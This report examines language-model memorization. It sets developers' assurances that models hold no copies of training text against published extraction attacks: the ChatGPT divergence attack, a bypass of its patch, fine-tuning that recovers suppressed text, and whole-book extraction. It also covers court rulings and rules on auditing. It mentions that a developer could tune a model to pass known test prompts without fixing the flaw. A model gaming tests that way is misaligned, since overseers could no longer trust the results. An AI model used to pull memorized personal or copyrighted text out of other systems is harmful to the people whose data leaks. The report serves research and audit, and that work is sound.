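Refusal training and unlearning also change the weights, but without tests that include further training, the results show only how the model responds to the prompts tried, not whether what it knows has changed. Test results for filters apply even more narrowly, to one product, accessed in one way, on the date of the test. The Azure result shows why the access method matters. Filters also offer no protection once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the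 filter.

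## Developers' assurances compared with outside findings

While researchers were extracting training text from language models, developers claimed to regulators, courts and the public that the same models hold no copies of their training text, that copying is rare in normal use, and that safeguards stop it.

### What the developers said

In February 2019, OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-2 included an early measurement of how often the model repeated its training text. The researchers prompted GPT-2 with web articles left out of training and measured what share of the eight-word sequences in its continuations also occurred in the training data. The median was 2.6 percent for the articles' real continuations, while most of GPT-2's continuations were below 1 percent. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 repeated its training text less often than new human writing did. They also reported that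 GPT-2 could recite the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about 40 times in the training data, when prompted with its opening.

In March 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's technical report with a system card describing the model's risks. The card lists privacy measures, including training the model to refuse requests for private information and removing personal details from the training data where feasible. OpenAI did not report how often GPT-4 repeated training text, and it withheld the model's size and the composition of its training data. It published no account of pre-release testing for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that researchers later made diverge.

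When the US Copyright Office asked for comments on AI that autumn, OpenAI said that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from, and Google said that the model itself contains no copy of the training data. According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the office that research had found extremely small rates of memorization. About four weeks after the comments were due, Nasr and colleagues published their attack on ChatGPT.

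On January 8, 2024, in a public reply to a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, OpenAI (2024) called regurgitation (reproducing training text) "a rare bug" and said it had measures in place to limit memorization and prevent copying. The statement came six weeks after the ChatGPT attack became public and 16 days before engineers at Dropbox reported a way around the patch. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's running account of the case, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon says that AI models have safeguards to avoid replicating what they learn from.

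OpenAI made all three claims in detail on September 4, 2026, when it asked a federal court in New York to decide two groups of copyright cases without a trial. It responded to the news publishers in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) and to a group of authors in a parallel brief (OpenAI, 2026). The authors' case concerns seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, so OpenAI's evidence there does not cover GPT-5 or later models.

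### Whether the models hold copies

In the brief against the authors, OpenAI writes that a model makes small adjustments to its parameters during pretraining and does not store any particular excerpt. It later accepts that a model can encode specific text, such as the Gettysburg Address or a much-quoted passage from a novel, and continue it word for word, which it acknowledges researchers call memorization. OpenAI therefore agrees with its critics on most of the mechanism but disagrees about whether to call the result a copy.

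The claim of "no copies" is true if it means that the weights contain no file with the words written out, and none of the extraction studies disputes this. But a compressed copy of a book has no readable words either, and it still contains the book. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report. As Rijo summarizes it, learned patterns range from abstract to specific, and a pattern that is specific enough is the memorized training data. Results from Llama 3.1 70B support this view, since a fixed program and a few opening words were enough to extract nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its weights.

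OpenAI describes memorization as highly atypical and says it happens when a passage appears hundreds of times in the training data. Repetition matters, but Xu and colleagues found that 16 copies could be enough for a model of 8 billion parameters to memorize a passage. OpenAI also writes that a model may reproduce "the next few sentences" of a memorized passage, but the authors' expert obtained 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62 percent of the book, and that the expert needed more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which supplied passages from the books. Those are fair reasons to doubt that most of the authors' books can be recovered from its models, but they don't explain the 1,899 words, a match far too long to be chance.

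Some OpenAI staff apparently expected the company's models to memorize training text. Authors Guild (2026), a brief by authors suing OpenAI, quotes an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made its models "want to regurgitate" their training text. Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on an unsealed brief by the Times, says that OpenAI employees expected in 2022 that GPT-4 would memorize a great deal of data. Parties suing OpenAI chose both statements, and neither comes with a measurement of memorization.

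### What the 0.00012 percent figure measures

OpenAI's main evidence that copying is rare comes from 20 million ChatGPT conversations that it had to hand over in the lawsuits. An expert it hired searched ChatGPT's replies for text from the plaintiffs' works. The table shows the results for which OpenAI gives both the number of cases and the sample size.

| Who searched | Works searched for | Conversations | Cases found | Rate |
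|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | The publishers' news articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert | The authors' 212 books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side | The authors' books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

OpenAI reports that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011 percent for the Times and the Daily News group down to 0.000002 percent for The Intercept. These figures don't all use the same unit. A rate of 0.000002 percent is one case in 50 million, but the sample has only 20 million conversations. The Intercept's expert may have counted individual replies, of which the sample has about 95 million.

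The copied passages were also short. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The 50-token test (about 38 words) would have excluded most of these cases. Judging by these searches, ChatGPT users very seldom received long passages from the plaintiffs' works.

However, the rate covers much less than OpenAI's 2024 phrase "a rare bug", because the expert searched only for the plaintiffs' works. A reply that copied a software licence, a stranger's email signature or a novel by someone outside the lawsuit would not have counted. The nearest figure for copying in general is 0.08 percent of gpt-3.5-turbo's output on short Wikipedia prompts, but that is a share of tokens, not conversations, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

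Even a tiny rate can produce many cases. The publishers say that OpenAI has archived tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations. If the sample is representative, every 10 billion conversations would include about 12,000 that reproduced one of the publishers' articles.

### The dispute over the sample

If the sample is representative, 24 cases imply a true rate between about 0.00008 and 0.00018 percent. The publishers argue that the sample is skewed. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, some of them after a court order to preserve them. They also allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample, partly because it had deleted the originals.

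OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the judge called the data unusable. It delivered a less redacted version on January 22, 2026, a week before fact-finding ended. According to The New York Times, many redactions remained, including some that hid the publishers' names and web addresses and made searching harder.

The replaced conversations probably matter less than the redactions. If the missing tenth had contained copying at ten times the rate of the rest, the overall rate would have been about twice as high, still only around two in a million. The publishers also object that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages. That affects their claim about the browsing feature, but text copied from a fetched page is not evidence of memorization. Redactions are harder to correct for because nobody can tell how many matches they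 hid.

The sample also reflects both the model's behaviour and its filter's. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (March 2026) reported that the judge had ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation. With the 20 million, these would make 108 million, the number that the authors' side searched, so that search probably included the earlier logs. If so, copying from the authors' books was rare even without the filter. If all 31 cases came from the 88 million logs, they would be only 0.000035 percent of them, half the rate that OpenAI's expert found in the other sample. The two sides may have used different search methods, so the comparison is rough.

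### How a rare event can leave a large total

OpenAI's rate and the extraction results do not contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Let w(p) be the share of conversations that use prompt p, and q(p) the probability that the reply to p contains copied text. The rate in ordinary use is

R = Σ w(p) × q(p)

where the sum runs over all prompts. An attacker chooses the prompt, so the amount of text an attacker can extract depends on q(p) for the best prompts available, however small their share w(p) is.

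If one conversation in 10 million uses a prompt that makes the model copy half the time, and no other prompt causes copying, then R is 0.000005 percent, a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's figure. But anyone who learns the prompt can enter it 10,000 times and collect about 5,000 copied passages. R is also the same whether those passages are all identical or all different, a distinction that would matter greatly to an attacker.

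OpenAI's 2019 test of GPT-2 also could not rule out rare memorization. It compared the median overlap with training data in GPT-2's text and in human writing, and its result was probably right. Carlini and colleagues instead looked for the few samples with the strongest signs of copying, and found hundreds that were memorized. A small number of such samples, including those that contain phone numbers, would not noticeably change a median.

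### The objection that nobody uses ChatGPT this way

Developers reply that such prompts are not normal use. According to the Daily Dot, OpenAI's lawyers said that the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples in its complaint, and that "normal people" do not use the company's products this way. OpenAI also said in 2024 that the examples seemed to come from old articles already copied across many websites, and that the prompts often included long excerpts.

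Deliberate extraction attempts in the lawsuits had modest results. OpenAI writes that its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. With more than 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 articles, he recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models and settings that ChatGPT users cannot access. They recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each.

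Even so, a share just under 2.6 percent could be a large number of articles. PPC Land reports that the publishers list more than 10.8 million works, including 6,030,928 from the Times. If that share held for the Times, it would mean partial copies of up to about 157,000 of its articles.

The objection matters more for some claims than for others. In a copyright case, one factor a court considers is the effect on the market for the original, and few readers would send thousands of prompts to avoid paying for an article. The objection is much weaker for privacy. Someone looking for leaked personal data is by definition an attacker, and a company would not call its customers' records secure if they were protected only from people who weren't trying to steal them. The difficulty of a prompt also has no bearing on whether a model holds copies, since the prompt does not put the text there.

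Contrary to the objection, some of the methods were also fairly ordinary. Two of the four commercial products that Ahmed and colleagues tested continued *Harry Potter* when simply asked to.

### Whether the safeguards stop it

OpenAI describes four kinds of protection. Before training, it removes duplicate text. It says that since GPT-3 this has covered more than exact copies, and that it later began to look for repeated phrases, such as lines quoted in many book reviews. During training, it avoids reusing an excerpt until it has gone through the whole dataset, and it applies standard techniques that discourage a model from relying on peculiarities of single examples. After pretraining, it teaches the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text. A filter then checks the output as the model produces it.

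OpenAI's filter stores its blocked strings in a Bloom filter, a compact index like the one Ippolito and colleagues used for GPT-Neo. OpenAI writes that checking against all its training data would be infeasible, so it ran internal tests to find the sequences most likely to leak and listed those. Text that the tests missed is therefore probably not on the list. Like the GPT-Neo filter, OpenAI's may also let through copies with small changes, depending on how it matches text, which OpenAI does not explain.

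OpenAI calls these measures "highly effective" and cites the rate of copying in the conversation logs. This is weak evidence, because most users never ask for anything that would trigger copying, so the rate would be low with or without safeguards. To show what the safeguards contribute, OpenAI would need to run the same difficult prompts with and without them. Nasr and colleagues, working outside the company, made a similar comparison between gpt-3.5-turbo and a less heavily trained related model. They found that assistant training reduces copying on ordinary prompts but leaves the text recoverable.

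OpenAI's phrase "prevent regurgitation" was too strong for gpt-3.5-turbo in January 2024, but its claim to have made copying harder was justified. An attack that extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted only about 4 percent of it from GPT-4.1.

### What the developers' published tests contain

Google publishes memorization rates for its open Gemma models. For the Gemma 3 report (2025), it used much the same test as for VaultGemma, counting both exact and near-verbatim copies. It also ran a detector for personal information on the copied outputs and reported finding none. These measurements are useful, and counting near-copies improves on older practice.

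The Gemma 3 test covers only discoverable memorization, so it does not show what someone could extract with other prompts or whether fine-tuning would recover more text. Google also did not make a matched comparison with unseen text, although the correction from doing so is small at 50 tokens. The results apply to models that anyone can download and test, not to the Gemini models behind Google's commercial products.

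In the system card for its o1 models, published in December 2024, OpenAI reported that the models scored at or near 100 percent on internal regurgitation tests. A model passes these tests by refusing to reproduce training text, so it could pass with every memorized passage still in its weights. OpenAI also writes that internal evaluations showed its refusal training to be "enormously successful", but gives no rates or prompts.

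Publishers suing OpenAI allege that it tested more than it published. According to The New York Times, an internal effort called Project Giraffe began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and led to the output filter. The Times says that by June 2023 the project had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and that OpenAI ran evaluations on regurgitation. The results are blacked out in the public version of the filing. The publishers also say that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its data in this way.

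### How serious the leakage is

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that the subject has received too much attention and that the threat from models repeating their pretraining data word for word is overrated, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times. They reason that most passages leave no recoverable trace because developers train on huge, varied datasets and usually make few passes over them. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they classified from leading conferences, 48.4 percent dealt with training-data leakage and another 43.6 percent with protecting users' conversations from break-ins or from the companies that hold them.

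Mireshghallah and Li worry more about threats that received less than 8 percent of the attention. An AI agent with access to someone's email may pass on private details, and a model may infer a person's location from an ordinary photo. They asked ChatGPT's research tool for the name of a person's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, and it found the name in a comment on a web page. An attacker who wants information about a particular person would do better with such a tool than with the divergence attack, which produced the details of whoever came up.

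The argument about repetition fits much of the evidence, including Xu and colleagues' tests with planted book excerpts and the rare strings recovered from GPT-2. But some secrets are repeated. Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite a study that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys in one Common Crawl archive, 63 percent of them on more than one page. A search tool also finds only what is still online, but GPT-2 reproduced text that site owners had since removed.

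Mireshghallah and Li's claim that such copying poses no significant copyright risk has held up less well. Within three months, a German court had ruled against OpenAI over memorized song lyrics, and Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly complete novels from a commercial product. Mireshghallah and Li made an exception for text learned after pretraining, because companies fine-tune on small datasets and repeat them more often. Mireshghallah later co-wrote the 2026 study that used fine-tuning to recover books.

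### What courts have made of the evidence

In the United States, the main question has been whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on how different the new use is and whether it harms the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. Both considered memorization, but neither treated it as decisive.

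In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books. He still held that the training was fair use, since the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and filters screened its output. He held that keeping books downloaded from pirate sites was not fair use. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which weakens the assumption that such filters work, although Alsup did not have that evidence and it concerned another author's book.

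In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria relied on tests in which neither side's expert could get Meta's Llama models to produce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, even with adversarial prompts. The 2025 measurements by Cooper and colleagues are consistent with this for the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, since they found that Llama 3.1 70B had barely memorized his novel *Sandman Slim*. A more sensitive test found that nearly a third of a book by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates, was memorized, though much of that at probabilities far too low for anyone to extract. The finding in *Kadrey* was therefore reasonable for the books in the case, but it is weak evidence of how much Llama memorized of other books.

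OpenAI relies on both rulings in New York. The Times answers that those plaintiffs had not shown that AI outputs competed with their work (Axios, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). On that question, OpenAI cites the regurgitation rate to argue that ChatGPT does not replace the articles. It repeated the figure of 24 cases on October 23 (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers' own motion covers only training, so a ruling on it might leave the dispute over outputs open. The judge had not ruled by November 2, when Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described the briefs supporting OpenAI.

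OpenAI did worse in Germany, where a regional court in Munich ruled in November 2025 on a case about nine well-known song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, brought the case. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data. The judges compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be coincidence, much as researchers reason about long copied passages. They held that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics, and that OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, was responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed.

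The same month, the High Court in London reached the opposite result in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that an image-generating model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. The two cases concerned different kinds of model, and unlike GEMA, Getty did not have a set of works that the model reproduced on request.

In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) write that no American court has yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy. They expect courts to take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. Lemley discloses that he used to represent the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Cooper co-wrote several of the extraction studies.

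Lemley and Cooper's test would make the legal status of a model's weights depend on the kind of evidence that developers and researchers dispute. Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. A commercial model's status might change when someone finds an easier prompt, even though its weights had stayed the same. Lemley and Cooper call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

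## Who can test these claims, and with what access

Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models have memorized, because outsiders rarely see the weights, training data or earlier versions of a commercial model. The attack on ChatGPT is the best-known reason to doubt that developers' own testing is enough. Researchers outside OpenAI spent $200 on queries and recovered thousands of training passages, some containing people's contact details, from a product already on sale. Either OpenAI's testers had missed the problem, or they had found it and the company had neither fixed it nor told the public. Either way, anyone relying on the company's testing would have thought the model safer than it was.

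### How much one missed failure proves

OpenAI has published no account of how it tested gpt-3.5-turbo before launch, so outsiders can't tell whether its testers missed the training-data leak or the company kept quiet about it. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent on queries understates the effort, because they also needed three weeks of computing to build and search their index of web text. OpenAI would not have needed that index, because it had the real training data.

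A single missed failure is weak evidence of the general quality of a company's testing, because outsiders see only the failures that testing missed. Suppose one company finds and fixes 95 of 100 serious flaws before launch, while another starts with only five and fixes none. If outsiders later find three of the five remaining flaws at each company, the public sees the same number of failures, although only the first company tested well.

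Outsiders were also slow to find the problem. ChatGPT had been public for eight months before Nasr's team recognized that it was copying training text. Others noticed its odd behaviour but missed the copying.

Anyone who ran the ordinary memorization test on OpenAI's chat model, inside or outside the company, would have found little, because the model completed only 3.5 percent of the passages it was known to have memorized. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the base model behind it might not have been hard to audit, but only OpenAI had that model. The people best placed to run an informative test therefore worked for OpenAI or had its permission, and the company has not said whether they ran one.

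### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with four kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only enter inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. *White-box* access lets the auditor make full use of the weights, including to train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

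The table applies these categories to memorization and separates some forms of access that commercial developers offer or withhold individually.

| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Enter prompts and read replies with every filter in place | Whether the model refused or a filter blocked the text |
| API | Send thousands of prompts automatically, change some settings and sometimes see token probabilities | Whether a low copying rate reflects little memorization or only suppression |
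| Fine-tuning service | Train a private copy further and test it again | Whether different fine-tuning data would have revealed more |
| Base model | Prompt the model before assistant training has changed its behaviour | What the finished product will output |
| Weights | Compute the probability of any passage, choose the decoding method and fine-tune without restrictions | Whether a given passage was in the training data |
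| Training data | Confirm matches, sample passages at random, count duplicates and check that control passages are unseen | What the model has memorized, without access to the model as well |

Commercial services do not fit neatly into the four categories. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning among the techniques that need white-box access, but the fine-tuning attack on ChatGPT used a service OpenAI sold to ordinary customers without releasing the weights. A company can therefore let outsiders run a powerful test for suppressed text while keeping the weights secret.

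Black-box access can be enough to prove that a model has memorized something. Ahmed and colleagues could not see token probabilities for any of the four products they tested, but a copied passage of 9,070 words leaves no reasonable doubt about memorization. Black-box access is much weaker for showing that a model has *not* memorized something, because the result depends on which prompts the tester thought of. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test prompts can change how the model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

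*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box testing. It argues that auditors need at least this much access, since the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Black-box testing also carries fewer of the risks of stronger access and works for any kind of model. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access.

The access needed to test a claim about memorization depends on the claim. To test whether users rarely receive copied text, testers should examine the product and, if possible, its usage logs. The claim that a model holds no copies is about its weights, and querying the product can refute it but not confirm it. Testing a claim that one person's data was removed requires the most access. A convincing test would need the original passages, the ability to fine-tune the model on unrelated text, and matched passages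 the model has not seen for comparison.

Developers have reason to fear that outsiders given access to a model's weights might copy them. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called *de facto white-box access*, in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's servers but cannot download the weights. They also suggest secure research sites and legal agreements like those in other audited industries. An auditor with this access could measure memorization in a base model and take away only the scores.

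Outsiders also need a model that stays the same. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that researchers often want both the base and the aligned model, and lasting access to a fixed version. Companies usually offer neither. OpenAI has since blocked the prompt that made ChatGPT diverge, and Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface before the study of whole-book extraction came out. Other researchers may therefore be unable to repeat these experiments exactly.

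### What the ChatGPT researchers recommended

Nasr and colleagues called for tests of the base model, the aligned model and the complete product, including the API. They also thought companies should combine internal testing with testing by users and independent organizations. They warned developers not to train and deploy language models for privacy-sensitive applications without extreme safeguards.

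The researchers who advised testing base models also raised an objection to that advice. A base model trained on the whole internet can produce hate speech, and alignment is meant to stop it. Finding hate speech in the base model therefore reveals little about the finished product, and a company could reasonably ignore the result.

The objection is weaker for memorized text because a base-model test can show which passages the weights encode, even though it doesn't predict how often users will see copied text. If one of those passages contains a customer's address, the developer can check whether the finished product gives it out and can remove the page before training the next model. Suppressed text can also come back after fine-tuning, and a company that sells fine-tuning can't control everything its customers will train on.

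Testing the product is still necessary because different ways of accessing a model may have different safeguards. When a reporter tried repeated-word prompts after OpenAI's patch, GPT-3.5 behaved differently on OpenAI's API than on Microsoft's cloud service.

### Who found the copying

Some of the researchers who extracted training text worked for AI companies. Two OpenAI employees co-wrote the GPT-2 study. The 2023 ChatGPT study had ten authors, seven of whom listed Google DeepMind as an employer, three of them alongside a university. The other three came from Cornell, the University of California, Berkeley, and ETH Zurich. The study that extracted books from commercial products had four authors, all at Stanford and one also at Yale.

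The researchers' affiliations matter because each group had different resources. The DeepMind researchers could index 9 terabytes of text and generate hundreds of billions of tokens with open models. But they had no more access to ChatGPT than any paying customer. They did not have its base model or training data, and they could not test it before launch.

Researchers who work for a competitor have a reason to look hard for a rival's flaws, and perhaps less reason to publish flaws in their employer's products. The 2025 version of the study partly addresses the second concern by reporting that a similar attack worked on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers' commercial interests also matter less when others can check their results, and copied passages are easy to check against the original web pages.

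The university researchers were more independent but had less money. The cost of long runs limited how many books Ahmed and colleagues could test. They chose most of them using earlier work with an open model, and would otherwise have had to guess which books to try.

OpenAI's own employees had the widest access, but the company decided what to publish about their results. If every capable tester worked for the developer, nobody could run the same test on several companies' models and publish the comparison, or dispute a company's description of its own findings. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that no company had published reproducible evaluations of how well its safeguards worked. They quote a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

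### What holds outside testers back

Testing a commercial model for memorization often means breaking its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms for popular products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in those products, including work on bypassing refusals. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

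An artist testing the image generator Midjourney found that it reproduced existing pictures, and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Midjourney also changed its terms to threaten legal action against users who infringe copyright. According to Longpre and colleagues, Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

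Researchers in the United States also face legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorization, and a developer might argue that this covers unusual uses of its model. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and those measures might include a safeguard against copying. It is unclear how either law applies to prompts. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company alleged in a motion to dismiss that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

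Nobody has measured how much research these risks prevent. Longpre et al. rely on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to begin. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The extraction studies went ahead despite the terms, so the risks do not stop everyone, but well-funded teams at large institutions are probably the hardest to deter.

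Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers, sometimes with free credits. Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute for independent access, because the company chooses who takes part and may never reply to applicants who have no contacts there.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues propose two for research on AI products. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith, and would waive any terms that forbid their tests. Under the technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts, or would offer a fair appeal if it did.

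Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, a company would no longer be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Universities or non-profit organizations could vet researchers in advance, much as the University of Michigan has done for access to Meta's social media data. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protections to some model safety research, but Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the change unclear.

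The proposed rules suit security research better than memorization research. They would require a researcher who comes across other people's data to stop testing, report the problem at once and delete every copy. Read strictly, they would have forced Nasr and colleagues to stop at the first email signature containing a stranger's details, before they could measure how common such leaks were. Rules for extraction research could instead let researchers keep a protected sample long enough to measure and verify the leak.

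A company also cannot waive other people's rights. OpenAI can promise not to sue a researcher who extracts a novel from its model, but the novelist can still sue. In that case, the draft would only commit the company to making known that the researcher acted in good faith. Companies cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution either, and Longpre and colleagues look to governments for that protection.

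*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, proposed a standard report form for AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports about more than traditional security problems, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone whose products might be affected. A shared system would suit memorization well, because one extraction method can work on several companies' products. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, had to notify four companies separately about a single procedure.

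### Ninety days

Both the ChatGPT and whole-book studies gave companies 90 days' notice before publication, citing the policy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. The delay lets a company protect its users before attackers learn the method, and the deadline stops it from hiding the problem indefinitely.

A 90-day deadline suits a bug that a company can fix with an update. It suits memorized text less well, because the company would usually have to train a new model to be sure of deleting the text. In practice, the deadline gives the company time to block an exploit, though the book-extraction procedure still worked on some products when its 90 days ended.

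Delaying publication of an attack achieves even less for models with public weights, because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The delay also does nothing for the people whose details a model gives out. Researchers who extracted training data from GPT-2 went further by asking one such person's permission before publishing a redacted example.

### What European privacy regulators ask for

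The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer that can show its model is anonymous is largely free of the regulation when it operates the model, even if it broke the law while collecting the training data.

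The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites both the GPT-2 and ChatGPT extraction papers and notes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It does not matter that the parameters look nothing like the original text if someone can still extract the information. Developers, by contrast, argue that a model holds no copies because its weights contain no stored text.

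A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, and that the data appears in reply to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and how much time and money they would take.

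Because the test applies to every person, a low average rate of copying is not enough. Suppose a training set names ten million people, and a model reliably outputs the phone numbers of 20 of them when prompted. The average risk is one in 500,000, but the model fails the test because of those 20. OpenAI's figure for news articles, 24 cases in 20 million conversations, would therefore not settle whether a model is anonymous even if the search had covered personal data.

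The EDPB distinguishes between controls on a model's outputs and what the model contains. Refusals and filters may make it harder to get personal data through queries but may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the weights. Regulators should consider such access when they judge whether a model is anonymous, and they can expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

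The board holds, consistent with the extraction studies, that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. A developer should ideally document who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, along with the results. A regulator that can't confirm from these documents that the measures worked can conclude that the company has failed to meet its duty of accountability.

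Of the rules discussed here, this opinion addresses memorization most directly, but it leaves large gaps for outside testing. It covers personal data but not novels or news articles, and its list of evidence guides regulators rather than setting mandatory tests. It also does not require an independent tester, so a company can have its own staff do the testing.

### What the EU code of practice leaves out

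The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. A code of practice sets out what this involves, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. Its drafters changed their approach to memorization before finishing it. The third draft, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, asked developers to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model "memorizes copyrighted training content" so heavily that it repeatedly produces infringing outputs.

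COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, no longer contains a measure aimed at memorization in the model itself. Signatories instead commit to appropriate and proportionate safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in infringing outputs. A refusal or an output filter could satisfy this wording while the text stays in the weights.

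The commitment applies even when a developer supplies the model to another company, so the developer can't rely only on a filter in its own chatbot. This may push it toward changing the model itself. But the copyright chapter, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not set a memorization test or a limit on copying, or require developers to let outsiders check the safeguards.

Copyright holders who think a signatory has broken its commitments can submit a complaint, but it must be precise and well supported. An author would probably need examples of copied output, and so would have to test the model or find someone who can. The chapter also asks signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, and it contains no exception for people who extract text to test a safeguard. This could make it riskier to gather the evidence a complaint needs.

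The code's separate chapter on safety and security has ten commitments, including assessing systemic risks and reporting on measures to reduce them, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). Systemic risks are much larger dangers, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, so a leaked address or a copied novel would not normally qualify. At the time of publication, the EU's AI Office was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

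### State law and voluntary audits in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Memorized phone numbers and books fall well outside that definition, so a company could comply without measuring how much text its model has memorized.

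Developers can also give auditors access voluntarily. As of January 2024, however, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond querying it and reading limited documentation. Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ordinary replies revealed almost none of what it had memorized, and an evaluator with such limited access would face the same difficulty today. To assess memorization, outside evaluators would need to query the base model, fine-tune the finished one and search the training data. They would also need the right to publish results that the company disliked.
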